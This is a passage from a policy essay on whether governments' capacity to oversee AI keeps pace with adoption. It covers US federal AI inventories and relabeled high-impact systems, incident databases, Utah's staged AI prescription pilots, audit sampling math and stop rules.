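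The shortage of skilled people predates the AI. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Lawfare's explanation is compatible with his but puts more of the blame on the Pentagon, for scrapping practices introduced under a 2022 plan to prevent this kind of mistake.

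Outsiders have struggled to check any of this. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (Jerusalem Post) reported in July, citing CNN, that the military had put off the standard intelligence review of the attack. That month, Democratic senators gave the administration a week to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, experts commissioned by the UN's main human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime (Associated Press, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*). The State Department said it did not consider their report credible. In October, Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that the Pentagon would not publish its own report until after the November 3 elections, and it does not appear to have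 published it since.

Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed or whether the military has corrected whatever went wrong. Errors like a faulty entry in a target database may exist in many other places.

### Whether AI can make checking easier

Some officials have concluded that their agencies can no longer have people check AI output at all. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. A human in the loop is a person who must act or approve before an automated process continues. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back to people (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

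He said the agents should have as few privileges as possible, and that an agency should let them run alone only if it has a good framework for managing risk, has analyzed its networks and monitors them continuously. Limiting what an agent can do is a sensible way to reduce the need for oversight, and it suits his field. An agent that can read network logs but not change anything can do little damage before someone reads its report. The approach would work much less well for decisions about food assistance, where a wrong refusal does harm as soon as it takes effect.

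Rojas was giving his own view at a conference, and other officials there disagreed. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child, where the adult who handed it over remains responsible. But Rojas's reasoning weakens the hope that adopting AI will free up the resources to oversee it, because the cuts that made AI attractive to his department also removed the people who would have checked it.

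AI could free staff time for checking its output. A State Department official at the same conference estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. In an office of 1,000 people, that would be 2,000 hours a week, equal to 50 full-time employees. If managers assigned even half of that time to review, the office would have more time for it than most agencies have had before.

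Whether any time is left over depends on how long a proper check takes and what managers do with the time saved. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to write a decision letter. With AI, the draft takes 1 minute and checking it against the file takes 12. An office that writes 100 letters a day would need about 22 hours for them instead of 50. It could use the other 28 hours to check more thoroughly, or it could write up to about 230 letters a day and still check each one for 12 minutes. Beyond that, each additional letter leaves less time to check the others. If the agency cuts staff because AI saves time, that limit falls.

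AI can also help check AI output. OpenAI researchers trained a model to find mistakes in computer code, and reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that it caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. It also flagged mistakes that weren't there. People working with the model flagged fewer false mistakes than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so a similar tool would probably do better today. But code is a favorable case, because a reviewer can run it to see whether a reported mistake is real.

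A second model is less useful as a check on the first if both make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. An agency that has one model check another should therefore not treat their agreement as two independent opinions. Giving the second model different information may help more than buying it from a different company.

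Automated checks might catch targets like the school in Minab, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. If examining a target properly takes an analyst 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. If the software flagged 100 of them, 7 analysts could examine those in a day.

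The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. That includes the 900 targets that the software would pass, among them a school that appears in no public listing. The software's flags would also have to reach someone who can remove a target before the strike. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 gave an accurate warning seven years early, but it never reached the commanders.

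## What government inventories and incident records show

Robodebt and the school strike in Minab became widely known because something went badly wrong. Such cases can't show whether organizations that use a lot of AI usually control it better or worse than those that use little. That comparison requires records from many organizations, including those where nothing newsworthy happened. American civilian agencies have to publish such records every year, and the records are supposed to show which safeguards the agencies have completed for their riskiest AI.

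### The rules for high-impact AI

The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps many of the safeguards the Biden administration introduced a year earlier. These safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of visa applicants, fraud detection in public benefits and federal hiring decisions.

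An agency has to test such a system before deploying it and assess its likely impact. It then has to monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also collect feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review the impact assessment, and an official has to sign to accept the risk. This falls short of independent testing because the reviewer may work for the office that wants the system.

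Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memo, to document these practices. They had to stop any high-impact use that still did not comply.

The memo exempts a pilot of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though staff should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can also waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that complying would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

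Much of the AI discussed so far falls outside these rules. They do not cover national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses of AI. The memo also excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so it would not have counted Robodebt's averaging as AI.

### Counting uses

The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labeled 445 of them high-impact, and 215 of those are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Government Executive reports that the total rose 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140.

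Some of the growth is only better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research projects in its list. By Brookings' figures, NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase.

The total also includes many systems that nobody is using yet. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's data, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 314 retired uses and 1,479 that agencies were still developing or buying. A chatbot for 10,000 employees and a tool for three specialists may each count as one use. The number of uses is therefore a rough measure of how much an agency relies on AI, and it is even less reliable as a measure of how much oversight the agency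 needs.

Earlier inventories were worse. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford checked how well the government had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. They could confirm from public information that it had met fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have met some requirements without telling anyone, so the real rate of compliance was probably higher than the public could verify.

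In December 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories. In a separate review, it found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in Homeland Security's inventory wasn't AI. The department did not verify what its offices submitted.

### Safeguards at heavy and light users

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required answers about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so agencies were allowed to leave many of the fields blank. Of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 data, AI Analytics counts 45 for which agencies said they had finished testing before deployment, 82 for which testing was in progress and 318 with no answer. Only 16 had an established way for people to appeal. Brookings looked at deployed uses alone and still found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information. A missing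 answer doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, but it gives outsiders no information to check.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies around the April deadline what they had done. The table combines some of its findings with AI Analytics' counts.

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact uses | Safeguards reported around the April 2026 deadline |
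|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | No updated inventory; neither high-impact use had been deployed |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | Monitoring unfinished, independent review not completed |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | All nine fields filled in for the 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | No updated inventory |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | No updated inventory until July |
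| State | 60 | 3 | One use retired; some safeguards in place for the other two, but no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 29 | 2 | One label removed; the one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all requirements |

The agencies with the most high-impact AI include both good and poor reporters. VA has the most and reported the most about it, while Justice and Homeland Security, which come next, missed the deadline. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* notes that parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments but said they were working on them. Among the agencies with little high-impact AI, the Department of Labor said it had every safeguard in place for its only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

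VA also had help that other agencies lack, because an outside regulator had already examined many of its systems. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that, according to a VA spokesperson, a large proportion of the agency's AI uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. If that explains VA's record, the record supports independent testing more than it supports using a lot of AI.

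The agencies also supply the answers themselves. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, although its inventory listed two of them as unfinished. An agency can truthfully say it tested a system even if the test was poor.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) uses little AI and oversees it badly. It listed no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found it had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector also found that the inventory omitted a pilot tool for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. In January the agency had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. Managers said the tool was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector disagreed. The SBA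 accepted all six recommendations.

The agency's own records would have shown a small organization with no risky AI, and an outsider had to examine the agency to correct that impression. Comparing inventories would probably miss similar failures at other agencies, especially those too small to attract much attention.

Size also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Large agencies listed an average of 211 uses in 2025 and small ones five, according to Brookings, but large agencies also have more lawyers, engineers and auditors. Tracking the whole government over time avoids part of this problem. Between 2024 and 2025, listed uses rose by 69 percent, and uses that agencies labeled as risky rose from 351 to 445. Meanwhile, the government advertised 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, but Brookings found only 160 listings for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between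 the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report.

This counts against the idea that adoption leads to oversight, but the evidence is indirect. Job listings don't show how many specialists stayed or left, many of those specialists build AI instead of checking it, and the definition of risky AI changed between the two years.

### Labels that disappeared

An agency that can't finish the safeguards for a high-impact use in time can also comply by deciding that the use isn't high-impact. Several agencies changed their labels in April 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the high-impact label from an AI records management system in a version of its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* dated April 7, four days after the deadline. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was confirming the status of its uses through routine checks, but gave no specific reason for this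 change. The Department of Energy removed the label from its only two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It did not respond to a request for comment. VA kept its labels but retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which also exempted them from the safeguards.

Some of these changes may have been corrections. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision or action, and an agency that spends weeks assessing one has less time to assess a tool that reads scans. But an agency that has just missed a deadline also has a reason to classify its systems as less important. Outsiders would need a specific written explanation to tell whether a change was a correction.

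Homeland Security explained some of the changes in its July AI inventory update but not others, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department said a database of visa applicants was only an advanced search tool and not a principal basis for decisions, although officers use its facial recognition to look for fraud. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explanation and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a tool that reads license plates back to pilot status, though the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and also deleted its safeguard information.

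The department also reclassified a screening aid for airport security as high-impact. It retired ICE's Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. Retiring a system may be the most effective form of oversight, but the department did not say whether it had found anything wrong with the score. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford were still criticizing the department's disclosures in October.

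Agencies had also downgraded AI uses before the deadline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had lowered the risk label of 32 and raised that of eight. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that help FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. For more than half, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision.

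OMB's definition refers to "a" principal basis, so a risk score and an interview could both be principal bases for the same decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one. Agencies decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not.

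One of these is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE find people it wants to deport. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data". Those addresses can still determine which homes agents visit.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labels less than 1 percent of its AI uses high-impact, compared with 59 percent at VA. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that none of the four uses HHS had flagged as risky in 2024 carried the new label. One was a tool for sorting reports about the safety of migrant children released from the department's care. The 2024 entry said the AI would recommend which reports to handle first, while a similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting information and checking whether forms are complete.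 The lower label may be right if the department removed the ranking function, but if it only changed the description, a faulty tool could still delay help for a child in danger. The two entries have different titles, and HHS did not answer questions about them.

Few agencies have used waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed about 20 agencies' compliance plans and found no agency that reported granting one. By April 2026 the Energy Department had waived an independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool was not labeled high-impact, so the waiver may not have been necessary.

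The small number of waivers could mean that agencies rarely need exceptions, but it is also easier to decide that a system isn't high-impact than to issue a waiver. A waiver requires a risk assessment of the particular system, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. To decide that a system isn't high-impact, an official has to write an explanation, and some agencies have published explanations only a sentence or two long. The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of how many safeguards agencies have skipped.

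### Hiring tools

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to use the "principal basis" test more confidently. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes a memo advising that several uses of AI are generally not high-impact, including writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analyzing hiring data. OMB, however, presumes that AI that determines federal employment is high-impact.

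OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic behind the AI's output and then adopts that output, the official's review justifies the decision. The agency wants to shorten a process that takes 87 days on average. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says other agencies had been "overly cautious" in interpreting the standard. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* still requires written notice to the chief AI officer for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

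The argument works only if the review is meaningful, and the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that it is. An agency would find out by testing the tool, training its users and monitoring the results, but it may skip these and other safeguards once it decides the tool isn't high-impact.

The reasoning is also weaker for applicants the AI rejects than for those it recommends. If a tool scores 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the 50 best-scoring applications, the official has an independent reason for choosing among those 50, but the other 950 are rejected on their scores alone. Quinn Anex-Ries, the civic technology analyst who praised the GSA's contract clause, told FedScoop that clear guidance is good, but worried that AI could summarize candidates and make recommendations about them without the minimum safeguards.

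### Databases of AI failures

Agencies report the AI they use in inventories, while incident databases collect what went wrong, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors decide which ones describe an alleged harm or near harm involving AI, and they group reports about the same event into a single incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles and group them by event. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, from hazards, in which AI could plausibly have done so.

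Neither the OECD's incident monitor nor the AI Incident Database reliably counts failures in AI that governments operate. The OECD's monitor groups government with security and defense, and an incident can concern a government without any agency having used AI, as when someone forges a video of a minister. Researchers at Georgetown University recorded whether a public body had deployed the system, but only for part of the AI Incident Database. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of the scale of the harm, because the database counts all of Robodebt as one incident, the same as a delivery company's chatbot that swore at a customer.

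Counts of failures are also misleading because somebody has to find a failure before anyone can record it:

*recorded failures = actual failures × share noticed × share disclosed*

Two hypothetical agencies each make 100,000 decisions a year with AI. The first gets 1,000 wrong, and its staff notice 60 percent of the mistakes. The second gets 3,000 wrong, and its staff notice 5 percent. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 600 failures and the second 150. The first agency looks four times worse, although it made a third as many mistakes. If each corrects what it finds, 400 people are left with a wrong decision at the first agency and 2,850 at the second.

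Hospital error records have the same problem. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, expected better-run nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, she found that those with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. She thought this was because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the result shows how ranking teams by recorded errors can put the best ones last.

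An outside audit can correct for this bias. Suppose auditors re-examine a random sample of decisions at each agency until they have found 100 wrong ones. Staff at the first agency had already noticed roughly 60 of these, and staff at the second roughly five. Dividing the first agency's 600 known mistakes by 0.6 gives an estimate of 1,000 in total, and dividing the second agency's 150 by 0.05 gives 3,000. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if some mistakes are too hard for auditors to spot as well, for example because the file leaves out the fact that would reveal them.

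News-based databases are also biased, because journalists find more failures where courts publish rulings, officials release documents and insiders dare to talk. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is well documented partly because parliament, the press and a regulator investigated it. A government that classifies its systems or intimidates its critics may have an almost empty record. Comparing countries by their recorded incidents could therefore favor the more secretive ones, just as comparing a welfare office with a military command could favor the command.

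### Britain's transparency records

Britain asks public bodies to publish a separate record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, each record should describe how the tool works, who is responsible for it, what risks it carries and how people review its output.

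Few bodies took part at first. In February 2024 the government said it would make the standard mandatory for central departments. In November *The Guardian* reported that only nine records existed and that no department had added one since that announcement. By January 2025 there were 33, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and departments have published more since. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 32 said they had already deployed AI. Not every tool needs a record, so these numbers don't give a compliance rate, but it was evidently low.

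A department that publishes a candid record of its tool invites questions it could avoid by publishing nothing. That would make early publishers look more troubled than the rest, as with the agency that noticed most of its mistakes. Transparency rules work better when someone else knows which tools exist and can ask for the missing records, as the inspector general did at the SBA.

### Rankings of countries

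Two international indices come close to measuring adoption and oversight separately. The Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, scores countries on policies and actions that protect human rights as AI spreads.

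Countries that rank high for AI readiness often rank high for responsible AI too, but the order changes a good deal. In the 2024 editions of the two indexes, the United States came first for readiness and fifth for responsible AI. Britain came fifth for readiness and fourth for responsible AI, the Netherlands seventh and first, and Germany eighth and second. Singapore, South Korea and France took second to fourth place for readiness, but none was in the top five for responsible AI.

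No published study appears to have calculated the correlation between the two indices. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence that governments that adopt AI well also oversee it well, because both indices count national AI policies and use the World Bank's measures of how well countries are governed. If shared measures account for 40 percent of the variation in each index and the rest is unrelated, the indices will still have a correlation of 0.4. Wealth can also raise both scores, because rich countries can afford both data centers and regulators. To test the link, researchers would need to remove the shared measures and compare countries with similar incomes.

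The indices also mostly measure preparation. A country can be ready to use AI without using much, and can publish excellent rules that its agencies ignore. The Global Index report concluded that governance frameworks do not necessarily lead to responsible AI. The Netherlands came first only a few years after the childcare benefits affair, perhaps because the scandal pushed it to adopt stricter rules. A national score also hides differences between agencies. Each index gives the United States a single rank that covers both the VA, with its 90 documented high-impact systems, and the SBA, whose governance board had never met.

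## Arrangements that tie the pace of adoption to the capacity to oversee

The Pentagon's 30-day rule sets a deadline for adopting AI, even if oversight isn't ready. An agency could instead bar each expansion of an AI system until its staff can oversee the larger version. To write such a rule, the agency has to know how much more checking the larger version needs, which depends on what the checking is for.

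### How many cases to check

Suppose 1 percent of an AI tool's decisions are wrong and auditors check a random sample. Each case they draw has a 0.99 chance of being right, so the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains no errors at all is 0.99 to the power *n*. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, the auditors need:

*0.99ⁿ < 0.05*

The smallest sample that meets this condition is 299 cases. For other low error rates, the required sample is about 3 divided by the rate, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 cases.

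The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. In the hypothetical benefits agency with 40 reviewers, five of them could check 299 cases in one day at 6 minutes each, whether the tool decides 10,000 claims or a million. But finding one error doesn't show how common errors are. To estimate an error rate of about 1 percent to within half a percentage point, the auditors would need roughly 1,500 cases, a number that also doesn't grow with volume.

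A small sample will miss most of the wrong decisions. If the tool decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of the errors, and the other 97 will take effect. If it decides 100,000 claims at the same error rate, a sample of the same size will still contain about three errors, and the other 997 will take effect. Sampling can help an agency correct the tool itself, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, but it does little for a claimant whose benefits have already stopped.

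Checking 299 cases is also enough only if auditors recognize every error. If they missed 30 percent of errors, as people did in Wolfe's experiment when the tools they were looking for were rare, they would need to check 427 cases. A sample of all claimants also contains few people from any small group. If seasonal workers make up 2 percent of claimants, only about six of the 299 cases will be theirs. If an AI tool got a tenth of seasonal workers' claims wrong, those six cases would more likely than not contain no errors.

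Auditors therefore need a separate sample for each group they worry about, and new ones whenever the model changes. The work of measuring error rates grows with the number of systems, versions and groups, while the work of correcting individual errors grows with the number of decisions.

### Oversight budgets

The simplest way for an agency to make oversight grow with its use of AI is to reserve a fixed share of its AI spending for oversight. But spending is a poor measure of use when prices fall. Suppose an agency pays $1 a case to process a million cases and sets aside 10 percent, or $100,000, for oversight. The next year the price falls to 25 cents and the agency processes four million cases. Its total spending is the same, so it still reserves $100,000, which is now 2.5 cents a case instead of 10.

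A budget in hours could follow the two kinds of work more closely:

*oversight hours = (hours per sample × number of samples) + (hours per review × cases that need individual review)*

The benefits agency might decide to review every refusal individually, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without rent money, and to check only a sample of approvals. Its 40 reviewers can check 2,400 refusals a day. If the tool refuses 12 percent of claims, that is enough for 20,000 claims a day, except on the occasional day when five reviewers are busy with a sample. The agency would have to hire another 20 reviewers before extending the tool to 30,000 claims a day. Most wrong approvals would still stand, although the agency could estimate from the samples how common they were.

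Any fixed formula will also require too much spending on some systems, such as a tool that drafts travel forms, and managers can get around it by counting ordinary debugging as oversight. Funding for oversight doesn't guarantee that an agency can hire the staff, either. GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2025) lists hiring and developing an AI workforce, along with technical resources and budget, among the difficulties the department faced as its number of AI uses rose. If an agency can't fill the posts it has funded, the formula protects people only if the agency must hire reviewers before it expands its use of AI.

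### Staged release in Utah

An agency can also release a system in stages and relax its checks as results come in. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

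The company's own announcement has somewhat different terms. According to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a human. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

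The agreement test is fairly informative even with 100 patients. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations. If the true rate is 96 percent and each patient gets one prescription, the AI has about a 79 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100, compared with about 6 percent if the true rate is 90 percent.

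The test for serious harm is much weaker. A reaction that affects 3 percent of patients has about a 5 percent chance of not appearing among the first 100. Even seeing no serious reaction in 500 patients doesn't rule out one that affects 1 patient in 200. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so they are a sensible place to start, but the same number of patients would be too few for a riskier drug.

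A fixed 10 percent sample is also too small to catch uncommon errors reliably while use is low. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would check 100 and have only a 63 percent chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1 percent of cases. At 10,000 a month, they would check 1,000, far more than they need to detect such an error. A minimum number of cases would work better than a percentage while use is low.

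Utah may soon stop calling the later stages of the acne pilot meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state's AI office posted on November 24. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and has the authority to reject it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterward, or is done by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. By this standard, meaningful review in the acne pilot ends with the 100th patient. The draft would still allow such a system to operate, but only under a temporary agreement with the state.

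Utah is supervising a company's AI here rather than AI that its own staff use. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm. The state can withhold approval for the next stage without losing a tool that its own offices depend on. A benefits agency that released its own system in stages would have to be equally strict with itself.

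The state still depends on Nolla for much of its information. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser, and each disagreement the physicians record could delay the company's expansion. Under the agreement, outside auditors vetted by the state can receive patient data with the names removed. They could check whether the physicians are too lenient by re-examining a random sample of cases.

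Staged release delays the benefits of automation. Utah's first prescription pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, began in January 2026. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class by itself. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that a practitioner was still authorizing every request. Patients can still get renewals in the meantime, but the pilot isn't yet saving clinicians much of the time it was supposed to save.

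Choosing the threshold is also hard. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, another company that renews prescriptions, to reach more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Legion's AI has to pass a patient to a human clinician at signs of suicidality or mania, so a stricter threshold than for acne makes sense. But Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said at the conference Tanner covered that nobody knows whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis.

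### Stop rules

Staged release determines when an agency may expand its use of a system, and a stop rule sets the conditions for suspending it. The agency should write the stop rule before launch, when nobody has yet had to defend the system's record.

Suppose the benefits agency considers a 1 percent error rate acceptable and a 3 percent rate unacceptable. Each month auditors check 300 random decisions, and the agency suspends the tool if they find seven or more errors. If the true rate rises to 3 percent, the agency has about an 80 percent chance of suspending the tool in the first month. If the rate stays at 1 percent, it has a 3 percent chance of suspending the tool needlessly each month, or about one chance in three over a year. Checking more cases would reduce both missed problems and needless suspensions. The agency could also treat seven errors as a reason to check another 300 cases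 before suspending the tool, though a bad tool would then run for longer.

A stop rule fails if the agency can't do the work without the AI. If an office has laid off its caseworkers, claims will pile up when it suspends the tool, so its managers will look for reasons to keep using it. Keeping enough trained staff to take over the work is probably the largest cost of a stop rule, and it uses up part of the savings that made the AI attractive.

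Someone also needs the authority to apply the rule. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The pilot continued, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI has to pass complex cases to a physician and that patients can ask for one at any time.

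The state may have been right to let the pilot continue, since a practitioner was still checking every request. But the board, which had medical expertise, could not stop the pilot. That power belonged to the AI office, which had set the pilot up. An agreed stopping condition, such as a certain number of harmful renewals, would have given them a more definite basis for debating whether to stop.

### Security approval and capability evaluation

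Before a federal agency runs software on its networks, an official has to accept the security risk and grant an "authority to operate". This process, called accreditation, checks whether outsiders could break in, whether data could leak and whether the operators can repair known flaws. Capability evaluation checks whether the model does a particular job well, and a system can pass either check while failing the other.

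An agency can speed up accreditation without weakening evaluation. Once it has approved a secure hosting environment, many of the same protections can cover a new model hosted there, and staff need to check only what has changed. Evaluation results don't carry over as easily, because a new model may make different mistakes on the same task. A 30-day deadline might be reasonable for the security work but much too short for finding out how a model behaves in, say, battle planning.

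Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon's removal of bureaucratic barriers was long overdue. To show how unreliable frontier models can still be, they cite a benchmark on which such models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but two models at opposite ends of that range could have the same security approval.

Agencies can also speed up approval by making it provisional. An official lets a system operate for a limited time before its security review is complete, on condition that people or software keep monitoring it. This removes the long wait before deployment, and it suits generative models, which change too often for the approach Kane and Chaudhry call "test now, deploy forever". The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes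 that the Pentagon likewise keep testing its models against defined performance standards.

Security monitors mostly watch logins, data transfers and software versions, which look normal even when a model gives a wrong answer. A monitor could also track outputs, such as the share of claims that a tool refuses. This would detect a jump in refusals from 12 to 18 percent, but not a tool that had wrongly refused the same kind of claim every day since launch. Only someone who checked the answers against the files would find that error. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* makes a related criticism of benchmarks, that decision-makers still struggle to know whether AI works in the real world.

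Staff also have to read the alerts that monitoring produces. If the Pentagon tracked five measures for each of the 378 uses of AI it counted in February, and each measure had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, there would be about 19 false alarms a day. The three people in its Responsible AI Division could not investigate them all.

Spreading oversight work more widely would help. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the department's first AI chief said that a central test facility can't retest every update during a war, and suggested that military units might have their own qualified AI testers. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing monitoring tools with the nontechnical staff who will use them, because these workers are usually ill-equipped to turn technical measures into action. They also warn that public bodies often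 do part of a process by hand or in old software, where automated monitors can't track it.

### What Congress authorized for the Pentagon

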